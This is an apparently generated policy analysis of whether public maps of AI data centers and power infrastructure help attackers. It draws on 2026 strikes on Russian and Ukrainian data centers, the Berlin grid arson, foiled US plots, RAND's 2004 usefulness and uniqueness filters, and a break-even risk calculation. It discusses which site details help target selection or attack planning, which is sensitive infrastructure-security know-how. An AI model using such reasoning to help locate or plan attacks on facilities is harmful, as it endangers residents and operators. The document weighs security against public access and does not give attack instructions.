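Ukraine responded with similar strikes. Overnight on October 8, drones set fire to a data center in the Ryazan region owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of its normal level, according to figures in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). A second strike disabled part of a Yandex site in the Kaluga region. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that a third site, near Vladimir, was completely offline by October 11.

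The following week Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Ukraine also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte, bringing the total to five sites in five regions by October 23. Payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing. Experts told Euronews that repairs could take months or years. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that the effects also reached other countries where Yandex operates.

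These strikes matter more for AI than the ones in the Gulf, where nobody has shown that the buildings were used for much AI work. The Yandex sites held the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss to set back Russian AI. It doesn't expect the loss to set back the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

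The Ukrainian hacktivists' map of Russian data centers came out in September, and within weeks Ukrainian drones were hitting such sites. The timing makes this the most suggestive link between a map and an attack on data centers, but it doesn't show that the attackers used the map.

But retaliation explains the timing better. Kyiv gave it as the reason for the strikes, and Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers had begun only in late September. A few hours after the first strike on Yandex, Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, wrote that Ukraine could respond in kind. Ukraine had also spent months attacking the infrastructure of large Russian businesses, including warehouses, so its forces already had ways of finding commercial buildings. Somebody in the armed forces may have looked at the hacktivists' map, but there is no evidence that anybody did.

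Ukraine also would not have needed much help choosing targets. Antoniuk counts only five Yandex data centers in Russia, and a ranking saves little work with so few candidates. By October 11, Ukraine had hit three of the five in four days.

Yandex had itself published some of the most useful information. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the company's blog for the location of the supercomputers, which Yandex had celebrated there as among the most powerful in the world. On the day of the first strike, Meduza reported that the building was part of a former machine tool factory and housed two of the three supercomputers. An independent mapmaker who had left the site off a map would have hidden very little. The Sberbank building differs slightly because it was unfinished and might have been missing from an older map, but how Ukraine found it is not public either.

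Sabotage outside the war zone is harder to classify. On October 18 somebody tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania. CEOBS reports claims that Russia commissioned the attack, but thinks the target was more likely equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. A data center map doesn't show whose equipment is in a building. If Russia did commission the attack, its intelligence services may have given the attackers the address, and the question is then how those services got it.

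### The Berlin blackout

The case German politicians cite most often was an attack on the power grid, not on a data center. On January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge carrying power cables over a canal in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The outage affected roughly 100,000 people and 74 care homes, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* by the Polish research center OSW.

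About 10,000 households had power again within a day. Most of the others waited until January 7, as night temperatures fell to -8°C. Hospitals and schools could partly operate on emergency generators. It was the city's longest blackout since the Second World War.

A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility online. In its letter, the group named "the fossil fuel economy" and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI as targets, and called on others to sabotage data centers and the chip industry. The attackers hit the power supply of a residential area, so a map of AI data centers would have been no use to them, although a map of the power grid might have been.

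German authorities said within days that the letter was genuine. But people claiming to be the original Volcano Group, which carried out an attack in 2011, published their own letter distancing themselves from the fire. They said they had targeted the military and never basic services. Nobody has been able to verify who wrote either letter.

#### Three explanations of how they found the bridge

Franziska Giffey, then Berlin's senator for energy, said that the attackers had probably used publicly available data to choose the location. "You can find a lot of information on the internet," she said, arguing that security should now come before transparency. Her remark is hard to test because it could refer to almost any public source, including OpenStreetMap, planning documents and the grid operator's own website. According to Stromnetz Berlin's *Netzdaten Berlin*, the operator has published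 grid data since 2012 in eight categories, which include figures such as the length of its circuits.

The Volcano Group said the opposite. In its letter the cables were "not publicly documented".

Brown disputes the group's account of the facts and disagrees with Giffey about what the facts imply. He confirms that the bridge is on the Open Infrastructure Map, but concludes that open data did not contribute to the threat because the bridge is also visible in satellite images and from the path along the canal. heise online's *Berlin attack on power supply* confirms that a public path runs along the bank below the bridge.

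All three go further than the evidence. Giffey spoke within days of the fire, before the police had identified anyone, so she was guessing. The group had reasons to lie, such as to look clever or to protect someone who had given it information. Brown shows that the attackers didn't need a map, but they could still have used one, since someone planning an attack from home might well look at a map before walking along the canal.

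The two factual claims may conflict less than they seem to. A map can show a bridge with cables on it without showing which homes would lose power if the cables failed. Brown says that open grid data supports only a rough estimate of how power flows, because it lacks operating details such as outages and switching. So the group may have meant that the cables' role was undocumented, rather than that the bridge was missing from maps. If so, this would be a case of attack planning that used knowledge no public map contained.

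It is also unclear how much the attackers knew about the cables' role. OSW sees the choice of location as a sign of great professionalism, and the group claimed in its first letter that it had deliberately picked a wealthy part of the city. But in a second statement, on January 8, it said it would have chosen a warmer time of year if it had known the full consequences. If that is true, the attackers may have understood the grid rather poorly and caused much of the damage by luck. But the statement may have been an excuse, since people had spent days in unheated homes.

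The attackers of January 2026 seem at least as likely to have found the bridge through local knowledge as from a map. The German government's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026) lists attacks in Berlin that groups using the Volcano name claimed in 2011, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and two on the power supply of Tesla's factory outside the city, in 2021 and 2024. Most of these attacks were on cables or railway equipment. People who had been carrying out such attacks in one city for years would have had plenty of chances to notice the bridge. But the 2026 attackers may have shared only a name with the earlier groups.

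#### What investigators have established since

Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation on January 6, as DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported. The government said in February that the investigation covered whether the letters were authentic and how the attackers prepared, which would include how they chose the bridge. The government refused to give any findings because that could hinder the investigation.

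Green members of parliament also asked whether anybody had used parliamentary questions to gather information about infrastructure like the bridge. Other politicians had voiced a similar suspicion about the far-right AfD. The government neither confirmed the suspicion nor ruled it out, replying only that all such questions are in a public database and that it had no duty to look them up.

By mid-July federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough, according to Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*. Four days later the same newspaper reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects (Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*). This was the first real chance to learn how the attackers had found the bridge, because suspects can have phones and notebooks that might show it.

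In a related case, arsonists attacked the power supply of a technology park in southeast Berlin in the autumn of 2025. Police later carried out a large raid, which four people suspected of taking part in the attack are challenging in court, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag in Berliner Südosten* (2026). A trial in either case could establish whether the attackers used a map.

The most informative statement so far comes from BDK, the union of criminal investigators, which would like less information to be public. BDK said in September, two months after the reports about suspects, that there was no evidence that recent saboteurs had used government publications. Its statement doesn't cover private maps such as OpenStreetMap, and investigators may know things that the union can't repeat. But if the police had found that the attackers relied on official data, BDK would have had good reason to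 want it known. Nothing made public since January supports Giffey's guess, on which German politicians have based a good deal of policy.

### Two plots in the United States

Prosecutions in the United States are more useful, because investigators there have sometimes watched attackers plan. The first data center case to draw wide attention was against Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia.

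According to the US Justice Department, someone who had seen Pendley's posts on a militia website contacted the FBI in January 2021. Pendley then told an informant that he planned to attack Amazon's data centers and hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. In late February he sent the informant a list of data center addresses. He later showed an undercover FBI employee a map of the Virginia site that he had drawn by hand. On April 8 he collected what he thought were explosives, and the FBI arrested him. He pleaded guilty that June and received a ten-year sentence in October.

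The list is the closest thing to evidence that someone planning to attack a data center used published locations. Pendley had no intelligence service helping him and doesn't appear to have had a source inside Amazon, so he probably got the addresses from something public. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcements where he got them. He could have used a map, a commercial directory, news stories, or some combination. Withdrawing one map would leave the other sources available.

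The addresses helped him choose a target but not much else. He drew his own map of the site, which suggests that the list lacked what he wanted for planning the attack. He also greatly overestimated the effect of an attack, since no single site carries anything like 70% of the internet. A map with accurate capacity figures might have corrected that mistake, which could have discouraged him or sent him to a different building. A stranger stopped him by reporting his posts.

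The clearest documented use of a public map comes from a plot against the power grid. Between late 2022 and early 2023, Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, and Sarah Clendaniel planned to attack substations around Baltimore. The Justice Department says Russell posted links to open-source infrastructure maps that included the locations of substations. An FBI informant was in contact with both, and police arrested them before they could act. Clendaniel received an 18-year sentence in 2024. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and he received a 20-year sentence that August.

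This case is evidence against the claim that public infrastructure maps play no part in attacks. Supporters of restriction worry about people like Russell, an amateur with no state backing who used a ready-made map and passed it on. His links also show that one person can spread a map to people who would never have looked for it.

The case is weaker evidence that restricting the maps would have stopped the plot. Clendaniel lived in the Baltimore area and could have found some substations by driving around. Russell was committed enough to keep planning for months, so the lack of one website would probably have delayed him by an afternoon. Someone less committed might have given up, but court records would not include that person.

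Someone like Russell could similarly use a map of AI data centers, such as Epoch AI's, as a list of places to discuss, though those places would probably have more guards than a substation.

Smaller attacks on American data centers have also occurred, including some with homemade explosives that the American Security Project reports. The attackers may have been neighbors who needed no map. Court records settled whether public maps were used in the Baltimore plot, and could do the same for these attacks.

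### What the record can show

The number of cases without a documented map doesn't show that maps hardly matter. States don't publish how they choose targets, so if Iran, Russia and Ukraine had used public maps for every strike, the public record would probably look the same. Arsonists who escape don't usually explain their research either, and when they do, as in Berlin, nobody can rely on what they say.

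Investigators could realistically find evidence of map use only where they read the attackers' messages, as they did in the two American plots. Russell had public maps, and Pendley had a list of addresses that was probably public. Two cases are too few to estimate how common this is. Both plots also came to light through informants, so they over-represent people who talk too much, and careless people may be more likely to share links. Still, the two cases suggest that amateurs look up locations when they can.

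The record of attacks also doesn't show what secrecy prevents. Someone who gave up on attacking a data center because they couldn't find one would leave no trace, and neither would someone who saw on a map how large the site was and decided against it. The first case would be a reason to withdraw maps and the second a reason to keep them, but a list of attacks can't show how often either happens.

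| Case | Attacker | Target and effect | What is public about how the attackers found the target | What the case can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf, March 2026 | Iran | Two AWS sites in the UAE hit and one in Bahrain damaged; some data lost for good | Nothing; Iran gave only a reason for attacking | States attack commercial data centers. A map could have helped, but Iran had other sources |
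| Ukraine, autumn 2026 | Russia | Data centers of at least eight companies; in one attack, at least three people dead and 100,000 households offline | Nothing; Russia alleged military use of one site | Russia's stated reason would have required information that public maps don't give |
| Russia, October 2026 | Ukraine | Three Yandex sites, a Sberbank site and a VKontakte server farm; services failed for weeks | Nothing, though hacktivists had published a map and Yandex had written about its supercomputers | A map could have helped, but the owner had already disclosed a lot |
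| Vilnius, October 2026 | Unknown; Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia | Attempted arson, perhaps aimed at Starlink equipment | Nothing | Very little |
| Berlin, January 2026 | A group using the Volcano name | Power cables; 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses cut off | Giffey suspected public data, the group denied it, and the bridge was visible from a path | A map could have helped, but the attackers didn't need one |
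| Virginia, 2021 (foiled) | Seth Pendley | Amazon data center; no damage | He had a list of addresses from an unknown source and drew his own map of the site | An amateur used a list of locations, probably from something public |
| Baltimore, 2022–2023 (foiled) | Brandon Russell and Sarah Clendaniel | Substations; no damage | Russell posted links to open-source maps | Plotters did use public maps, though they may not have needed them |

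## How much a public map adds to what an attacker can already find

A public map helps an attacker only if it contains something they couldn't easily learn another way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US federal agencies hurriedly took maps and databases offline with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services, wanted to know how much such material helped attackers. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), the US research organization RAND studied how often it gave them information they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The report predates AI data centers, but most of its method still applies to them.

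### What attackers need

RAND first worked out what information attackers would need. Its analysts devised hypothetical attacks on a critical infrastructure facility, a military base, and a crowded cultural site. They estimated the damage and listed what the attackers would have had to know. Only the general conclusions are public, not the detailed cases.

The analysts found that information for choosing a target is abundant. But planning an attack usually requires detailed, current knowledge of a site's interior and security, which is scarce in public sources.

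Attackers can also observe a site in person. RAND divided sites into three groups: those the public can enter, such as train stations; those outsiders can watch only from beyond the fence, such as power plants; and a few government sites that outsiders can't watch even from there. Most AI data centers would probably fall into the second group. A visit usually produces more current information than a database, so RAND concluded that public maps were probably not an attacker's first choice.

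RAND also found that attackers can switch to another site if they know too little about the first, and that they will often settle for a result that is good enough. In one test, RAND gave an imaginary attacker less and less precise positions for a large facility. The expected damage hardly fell, even when the position was only as precise as a medium-resolution satellite image. This is another reason to doubt that moving the points on a map slightly would protect AI data centers.

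RAND still saw some value in secrecy. Hiding information might stop an individual with little time or money, though not someone who can afford to buy satellite images. It would work best for weaknesses that are temporary or that the owner can soon fix, and as a supplement to guards, barriers and spare equipment.

### What the government had published

A second group at RAND studied what geographic information was publicly available. It searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published such information. It chose 629 of their datasets that looked especially likely to contain something sensitive. It also searched more than 2,000 other websites and collected over 300 alternative sources from companies, universities, local governments and hobbyists, including a scuba diving site that described swimming conditions around offshore oil platforms.

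RAND's mapping experts first thought that 493 of the 629 datasets, or 78%, might be relevant to an attacker. When they reviewed the datasets with colleagues who had studied the imaginary attacks, they found none that an attacker would have needed and only 36, or 5.7%, that looked potentially useful. Most of those 36 helped locate a target. After they checked for alternatives, only four datasets, or 0.6%, looked both useful and hard to replace.

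Asking what an attacker would do with each record reduced the count from 493 to 36. That drop is a good reason not to treat every record that mentions a power plant as dangerous.

One of the 11 cases RAND studied in more depth was the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency publicly lists the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release. The inventory gave one oil refinery's address and chemicals, but anyone could get the address from a phone directory and the chemicals from state databases or environmental groups. A trade magazine had even described the refinery's security. RAND therefore considered the inventory insignificant to attackers. It also noted that the publicity had pushed many companies to pollute less, much as residents hoped to do by counting turbines in Memphis.

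Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets RAND identified, including the four significant ones. None of the other 35 was both useful and hard to replace, so by RAND's grades about nine in ten of the withdrawals had removed little of value to an attacker.

These percentages count datasets and don't measure how dangerous each one is. A single dataset that exposed a serious weakness could matter more than the other 628 combined. RAND's own staff also graded the datasets by rough judgment, and they couldn't open two of the four significant ones because agencies had put them behind passwords. RAND said it could not conclude that federal data never gave attackers a special benefit.

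### The three filters

RAND turned its method into three tests, which it called filters, for anyone deciding whether to restrict a piece of geographic information:

1. Usefulness: would it help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Uniqueness: is it hard to get elsewhere, including by visiting the site?
3. Benefits and costs: would the gain in security be worth what the public loses?

A publisher applies the tests in order and considers a restriction only if the information is both useful and unique. The Federal Geographic Data Committee, whose security working group had discussed the study with RAND, used nearly the same tests in its 2005 guidelines.

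RAND expected most location information to fail the uniqueness test. It made an exception for locations that reveal a little-known weakness, such as a point on which much of a power grid or telecommunications network depends.

The third filter is the hardest to apply because RAND looked for research that put a value on public access to geographic information and found very little. The closest evidence was about what agencies gained by using mapping software themselves. In 62 federal cases from the early 1990s, the savings were between 1.2 and 5.6 times the cost. Those figures counted only cheaper ways of doing existing work and left out safer neighborhoods and better decisions, the main benefits people claim for public maps.

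### What has changed since 2002

RAND collected its data in the spring and summer of 2002. Only five of its 629 datasets were mainly about communications, the category closest to data centers, compared with 114 about energy.

Much more information is now easy to find. Google Earth put detailed aerial and satellite images online for free in 2005. Cheap camera drones followed in the 2010s, and AI tools can now search permits and company reports in minutes. The outside layout of a site is therefore easier to get from other sources, so a publisher who applied RAND's second test today would have less reason to withhold it. But the same tools could make information for planning attacks less scarce, and RAND treated that scarcity as one of the defender's few advantages.

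RAND also found that about 40% of the datasets with at least some significance were tools for comparing sites, for example by how much energy they handled. Epoch AI's map is a tool of this kind. RAND thought such tools might help an attacker pick a more damaging target, but that most of them could be reproduced by simple analysis of other sources. It also saw no compelling evidence that attackers look for the best possible target.

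The largest gap in RAND's study is that it chose to leave out any new information people could create by joining datasets, for lack of time. Such aggregation is central to the case for restricting maps, and the study's reassuring numbers don't account for it. An example of what joining datasets can do was in the news while RAND was finishing its report.

### Sean Gorman's dissertation

Sean Gorman, a student at George Mason University, began mapping the physical internet in 1997 to learn how it affected local economies. After September 11, he and a professor, Laurie Schintler, turned to security. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post that Gorman had mapped every business and industrial sector in the US economy and the fiber-optic cables that connected them. He could select a bank in Manhattan and see which companies' cables ran into it, and he used mathematics to find the most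 important links.

None of his sources was secret. Blumenfeld wrote that he had found his material on the internet, but George Mason University (2003) said that he and Schintler had also bought data from companies. So the map is a slightly weaker example of what someone can do with free records than Blumenfeld's newspaper story suggested.

Officials and executives were alarmed. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and burn it. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project a "cookbook" and advised against distributing it openly. The university kept the work in a locked laboratory. When the team's computer crashed, they froze the hard drive, smashed it and rubbed magnets over it.

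Some people in government wanted to classify Gorman's dissertation. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, explained in an interview published by WNYC Studios that they couldn't, because classification applies only to the government's own information, except for information about nuclear weapons. He doubted that a terrorist would need a dissertation to find a weakness, but he thought Gorman was right to hold the work back if Gorman believed the danger was real.

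The strongest evidence that the map added information came from the networks' owners and users. Gorman and Schintler showed it to technology chiefs from the country's largest financial companies, who were amazed and concerned to see how much their systems depended on each other. They decided to hold an exercise with the telecommunications industry to practice for an attack. Each company presumably knew its own connections, but they all learned something new from the combined map, and they benefited from it without anyone publishing it.

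According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, the dispute ended after Gorman assured the Department of Homeland Security that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. He received his doctorate in 2004. Two years later he and two professors founded a mapping company, and Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

### What joining records added in 2015

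Because Gorman's most sensitive results stayed private, outsiders can't measure how much his joined map added. A later project, *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015), allows a better estimate because it mapped the long-distance fiber routes of the United States and explained each step.

The researchers began with nine companies that had published the exact routes of their cables. Then they added 11 companies whose maps showed only which cities their cables connected. To work out where those cables ran, they searched permits, environmental reports, contracts and legal settlements, and compared the possible routes with roads and railways.

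The finished map contains 542 conduits, which are buried tubes or trenches that hold cables. The nine detailed company maps had already supplied 512 of them, so the other 11 companies added only 30. The public records mainly revealed which companies' cables shared a conduit. One accident at a shared conduit can cut off several companies at once, and the researchers used this information to show that new cables in a few places would make the whole network more reliable.

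This time the Department of Homeland Security gave a grant to the project behind the map, according to UW–Madison's *Internet Atlas maps the physical internet to enhance security*, and researchers could get the data through one of the department's websites. VOA's *Detailed Map Reveals Hidden Backbone of US Internet* (2015) reports that the public version was deliberately less detailed than it could have been. The department may have become more open since 2003, but the maps also differ in detail, since the 2015 map shows routes between cities and Gorman's went down to individual businesses.

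Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the town of Greenwich's reasons for withholding its digital maps. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court called the database a "convenient compilation" of information already available to the public. The court was responding to the town's claim that the maps were a trade secret, so the phrase doesn't settle whether a compilation can be dangerous. The court also rejected the town's safety argument, which relied entirely on its police chief's testimony.

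Epoch AI's map is partly a convenient compilation, but its capacity estimates may be the only public figures for a site.

### Applying the filters to AI data centers

The table below applies RAND's filters to the five layers of information about a data center. Every entry is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Layer | Useful to an attacker? | Hard to find elsewhere? | Benefit of publishing | Overall judgment |
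| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Yes, for choosing a target | No for famous sites, somewhat for obscure ones | High for residents, reporters and grid planners | Publish |
| Outside layout | Somewhat, for planning | Rarely, since anyone can buy images | High during a dispute, low afterward | Publish what readers need to check a finding |
| Power and cooling capacity | Somewhat, for choosing a target | Often, though a site's size gives a rough idea | High for checking claims and planning the grid | Publish, but this is the closest call |
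| Hidden connections | Yes, for planning | Often | Low for most readers | Withhold in most cases |
| Security arrangements | Yes, for planning | Usually | Very low | Withhold |

The public maps mostly contain the first three layers, which help more with choosing a target than with planning an attack. RAND found that information for choosing targets was abundant, so a map usually adds less than its level of detail suggests.

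Capacity is the hardest layer to decide on because it is the only one that is often unique to the map and also has large benefits. It passes RAND's first two filters, at least weakly, so the decision depends on the third. The case for publishing it is that many people use the figures and attackers seem to care little about finding the best target. A reader who expects future attackers to choose targets more carefully could reasonably want less precise figures.

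Uniqueness also depends on the attacker. A public map may be an amateur's only practical way to locate an obscure site, while a state may have other ways. RAND gave each dataset one grade for a whole range of attackers, which hides this difference.

Maps of the surrounding power grid leave out operating details such as outages and switching. A map may show several lines near a data center, for example, but not which of them is supplying it at a given time. Brown argues that without these details, the maps can't support the precise modeling that would help an adversary.

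This is a good reason to think that no one can predict the consequences of a particular failure from open maps. But if RAND is right that attackers settle for good enough, some will act on only a rough idea of what will happen. The group that claimed the Berlin blackout may have done so, since it said afterward that it hadn't known the full consequences.

### A break-even calculation

To see how the third filter works with numbers, imagine a data center with a total capacity of one gigawatt. It would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's flat rate, which applies only to the part of the power that runs computing equipment. Suppose that putting the site on a public map raises the yearly chance of an attack destroying it completely by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. This figure is invented. The expected cost is then:

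$30 billion × 0.0001 = $3 million a year

In almost every year the actual cost would be zero. The $3 million is an average over many thousands of years, or over many similar sites.

Now suppose that having this site on the map is worth $1 million a year to everyone who uses it, which is also an invented figure. The map breaks even when the added chance of losing the site is:

$1 million ÷ $30 billion ≈ 0.000033, or 1 in 30,000 a year

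| Added yearly chance of total loss | Expected cost per year | Verdict if the benefit is $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (0.0001 percentage points) | $30,000 | Publish |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.001 points) | $300,000 | Publish |
| 1 in 30,000 (0.0033 points) | $1 million | Break even |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01 points) | $3 million | Withhold |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1 points) | $30 million | Withhold |

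The verdict on the map depends on differences in added risk that are too small to observe. If the map added a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of loss at each of the 99 sites it covers, it would cause about one extra loss per century. Ten years of attack records would probably look the same if it added no risk at all. Anyone confident in either verdict is therefore relying on an assumption about the added risk, whether or not they state it.

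Suppose a data center's yearly chance of total loss were 1 in 20,000 without the map. The map would have to triple that chance to add 1 in 10,000. Such an increase seems unlikely for a famous site that any attacker can find in the news, but more plausible for a large site that has received little attention. In a war the starting risk is much higher, but the attacker is a state with better sources than a free map.

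The map's effect also depends on whether it leads to new attacks or only redirects ones that would have happened anyway. If an attacker uses it to switch between sites of equal value, the second site's owner is worse off, but the expected loss to society is the same. If the attacker switches from a $5 billion site to a $30 billion site, the loss from a successful attack rises by $25 billion. RAND's view that attackers easily change targets suggests that redirection would be common.

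The $30 billion figure leaves out deaths, injuries and the loss of services people rely on, which for some sites would matter more than the building. It also assumes complete destruction, though partial damage is probably much more likely. A map could also lower the risk if it led owners to fix weaknesses, as Gorman's map led financial companies to prepare for an attack. The added chance would then be negative, and publishing would be right even if the map had no other benefits.

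By this calculation, publishing a redacted map can be better than publishing everything or nothing. Suppose that a site's hidden connections account for 80% of the added risk but only 5% of the benefit. Leaving them out would reduce the expected cost from $3 million to $600,000 and the benefit from $1 million to $950,000, so the map would become worth publishing. Those percentages are invented too, but the table suggests that hidden connections do account for a much larger share of the risk than of the benefit.

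### What a modern study would measure

A new version of RAND's study could replace many of the analysts' grades with experiments. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task, such as naming the ten largest AI data centers in a region and estimating their capacity. Some volunteers would have Epoch AI's map and others wouldn't, and half of each group would have AI tools. The differences in time and accuracy would show how much the map adds and whether AI makes it redundant. The volunteers should include beginners, because BDK, the German detectives' union, tested only what experienced investigators can do.

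Such a study should also cover the effect of combining public records, which RAND left out. Researchers could give a team the records one at a time and note what, if anything, each new record allowed the team to infer. To avoid publishing a guide for attackers, they could keep the site-level results private and let independent reviewers check them.

Measuring the map's benefits is just as important. Researchers could ask its users which decisions they based on it and what they would have done without it. Without the map, a utility might only have to pay a commercial firm for the same figures, while a residents' group might have to give up.

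Such an experiment could narrow the range of plausible estimates of the chance of an attack, but it couldn't reveal the chance itself. If the map saved a beginner only an hour, restricting it would stop only attackers unwilling to do an extra hour of work. If it saved a month, or most beginners failed without it, the case for restriction would be much stronger.

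## What blurring images and withdrawing maps has achieved

To hide places that anyone could once look up, governments and companies have blurred images, painted over them, closed databases and stopped selling satellite pictures. Few of these measures concerned AI data centers, but they offer the best evidence on whether hiding a large site works and who loses access to the information.

### The Stargate video

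On April 3, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the video opens on a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switches to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. Text on the screen reads, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

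The Next Web and w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) both quote the line, but neither examines whether Google had hidden anything. Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'* instead describes the opening as Google Maps zooming in on barren desert with nothing unusual in view.

An old image would show bare desert, because the partners launched the project in May 2025, less than a year before the video. Google's pictures of a place can be several years old, especially outside cities, and people often mistake their age. *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins* (Godin, 2026) describes how posts in September presented Google's pictures of Gaza as an update, although the pictures weren't entirely new.

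Old imagery is a likelier explanation for Stargate's absence from Google's map than a request to hide the site. Governments can ask Google to blur or remove sensitive information, as Vandermeersch (2026) notes in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, but there is no public evidence that anyone did so for Stargate. The date of the image would settle the question, since Google had nothing to hide in a picture taken before construction began. The Guard also had a reason to prefer the claim that the site was hidden, because finding a secret site sounds more impressive than finding one that its owners had announced to the press.

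Whatever the cause, the gap on Google Maps hid little from Iran. The partners had already publicized the campus and its planned capacity of one gigawatt, and a state can get current images from other sources. The gap mostly misled ordinary users, who would have seen sand when they looked up the site.

Google treated American bases in the region quite differently. Iranian strikes on one camp in Kuwait destroyed buildings including the headquarters and gym, which Vandermeersch found labeled on Google Maps. Experts told Bellingcat that such labels could have helped Iran choose targets, but that Iran had other sources. According to news reports, these included Russian satellite images. Iran also threatened a site that Google didn't show.

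### Yandex Maps

Russia has tried harder to hide places. News broke in January 2025 that a Moscow court had ordered Yandex, which runs the country's most-used map service, to remove detailed maps and images of an oil refinery in Ryazan. Drones had attacked the refinery four times in 2024, according to DroneXL, which cites Bloomberg. The court thought maps showing the refinery's workshops and storage tanks created a security risk.

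The order came too late to hide much, since Ukraine had already found the refinery four times. Ukrainian drones hit it again later that January and several more times during 2025. The order plainly didn't protect the refinery, but it may have had some effect, since nobody can say how many attacks there would have been without it.

In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a more elaborate edit, which Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site* describes. Someone had covered a missile site near St. Petersburg with trees copied from another image, leaving visible seams and repeating patterns. Google, Apple and Microsoft still showed the site. Marko Eklund, a former Finnish intelligence officer, called the secrecy pointless because Western and Ukrainian analysts use their own satellite images. He suspects that somebody carelessly carried out an administrative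 order.

A casual user won't notice a false forest the way they would a blur. But a reader who learns about one false patch has reason to doubt the rest of the map, which is a good argument for the 2005 US guidelines' rule against inserting false information.

Blurring an image marks the place it is supposed to hide. A Nordic and Baltic investigation found 119 blurred sites near Russia's northwestern border, according to Euromaidan Press. Anyone who repeats the search gets a list of places Russia considers sensitive.

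Blurring can expose the sites it is meant to hide, as Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists showed in 2018. He found more than 300 blurred sites on Yandex Maps in Israel and Turkey, many of them military. The surrounding land was sharp, so each blur revealed a site's position and outline, and readers could then look at the same spot on another map service. Without the blurs, they would have had to search both countries for buildings that often look ordinary.

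Blurring a well-known AI data center would not hide it, because news reports, permits and Epoch AI's map already show where it is. For an obscure one, a blur could be worse than no blur, because many data centers look like warehouses from above and the blur would show an attacker which building matters. Map services could avoid this by also blurring large areas of ordinary land, but that would spoil the map for everyone nearby. They could instead all use the same old image, but that would require competing companies in several countries to cooperate.

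### The closure of HIFLD Open

Withdrawing a whole database doesn't draw attention to any one site. On August 26, 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security closed HIFLD Open, a free portal with more than 300 national datasets. The datasets covered power lines, substations, cell towers, hospitals, nursing homes and evacuation routes.

The department said that hosting the data was "no longer a priority for their mission", according to Project Geospatial's *The Phoenix Project*, a white paper that calls for a volunteer-run successor. Security wasn't the stated reason. The department offered a spreadsheet of links to the agencies that had supplied the data. A restricted version of the portal still serves approved partners who sign data use agreements, but the department didn't move many of the open datasets there.

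Much of the underlying data stayed online, so the closure mainly removed the convenience of having it all in one place and one format. Volunteers preserved some of that convenience by making copies during the two months' notice the department had given. One Reddit user spent two days collecting more than 340 layers of data and put them in a public folder.

Those copies will stay useful to an attacker for longer than to the portal's intended users. An emergency planner needs to know which nursing homes are open this year, but a substation will probably stand in the same place for decades, so an attacker could use a copy from 2025 for a long time. A copy of Epoch AI's map would also stay useful to an attacker for longer than to its intended users, since it would still show where the older sites are.

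In its paper, Project Geospatial argues that the department misunderstood what it was closing, because the value came from joining, checking and standardizing the records. Project Geospatial is appealing for a replacement, so it has a reason to stress the loss, but the rush to make copies suggests that many users also valued the compilation. BDK, the German detectives' union, uses the same reasoning to argue for secrecy, since joined records can help attackers as well as planners. The closure removed the official compilation, but attackers and planners can still use the volunteers' copies, which are becoming outdated.

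### Exemptions and secrecy agreements in the United States

American agencies can also withhold particular records without withdrawing maps. The main federal rule on energy protects "critical energy infrastructure information." The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, created the category after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress strengthened the protection for the power grid in 2015. The rule covers engineering details, designs and weaknesses that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. People who show a need for protected material can get it if they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

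The rule sensibly withholds information that attackers need for planning and can't easily find elsewhere, but not what anyone can see. It is also meant to preserve researchers' access, though a residents' group that signs the agreement can't publish what it learns. For AI data centers, the rule mostly covers the power equipment that serves them, and it gives companies no general right to hide the buildings themselves.

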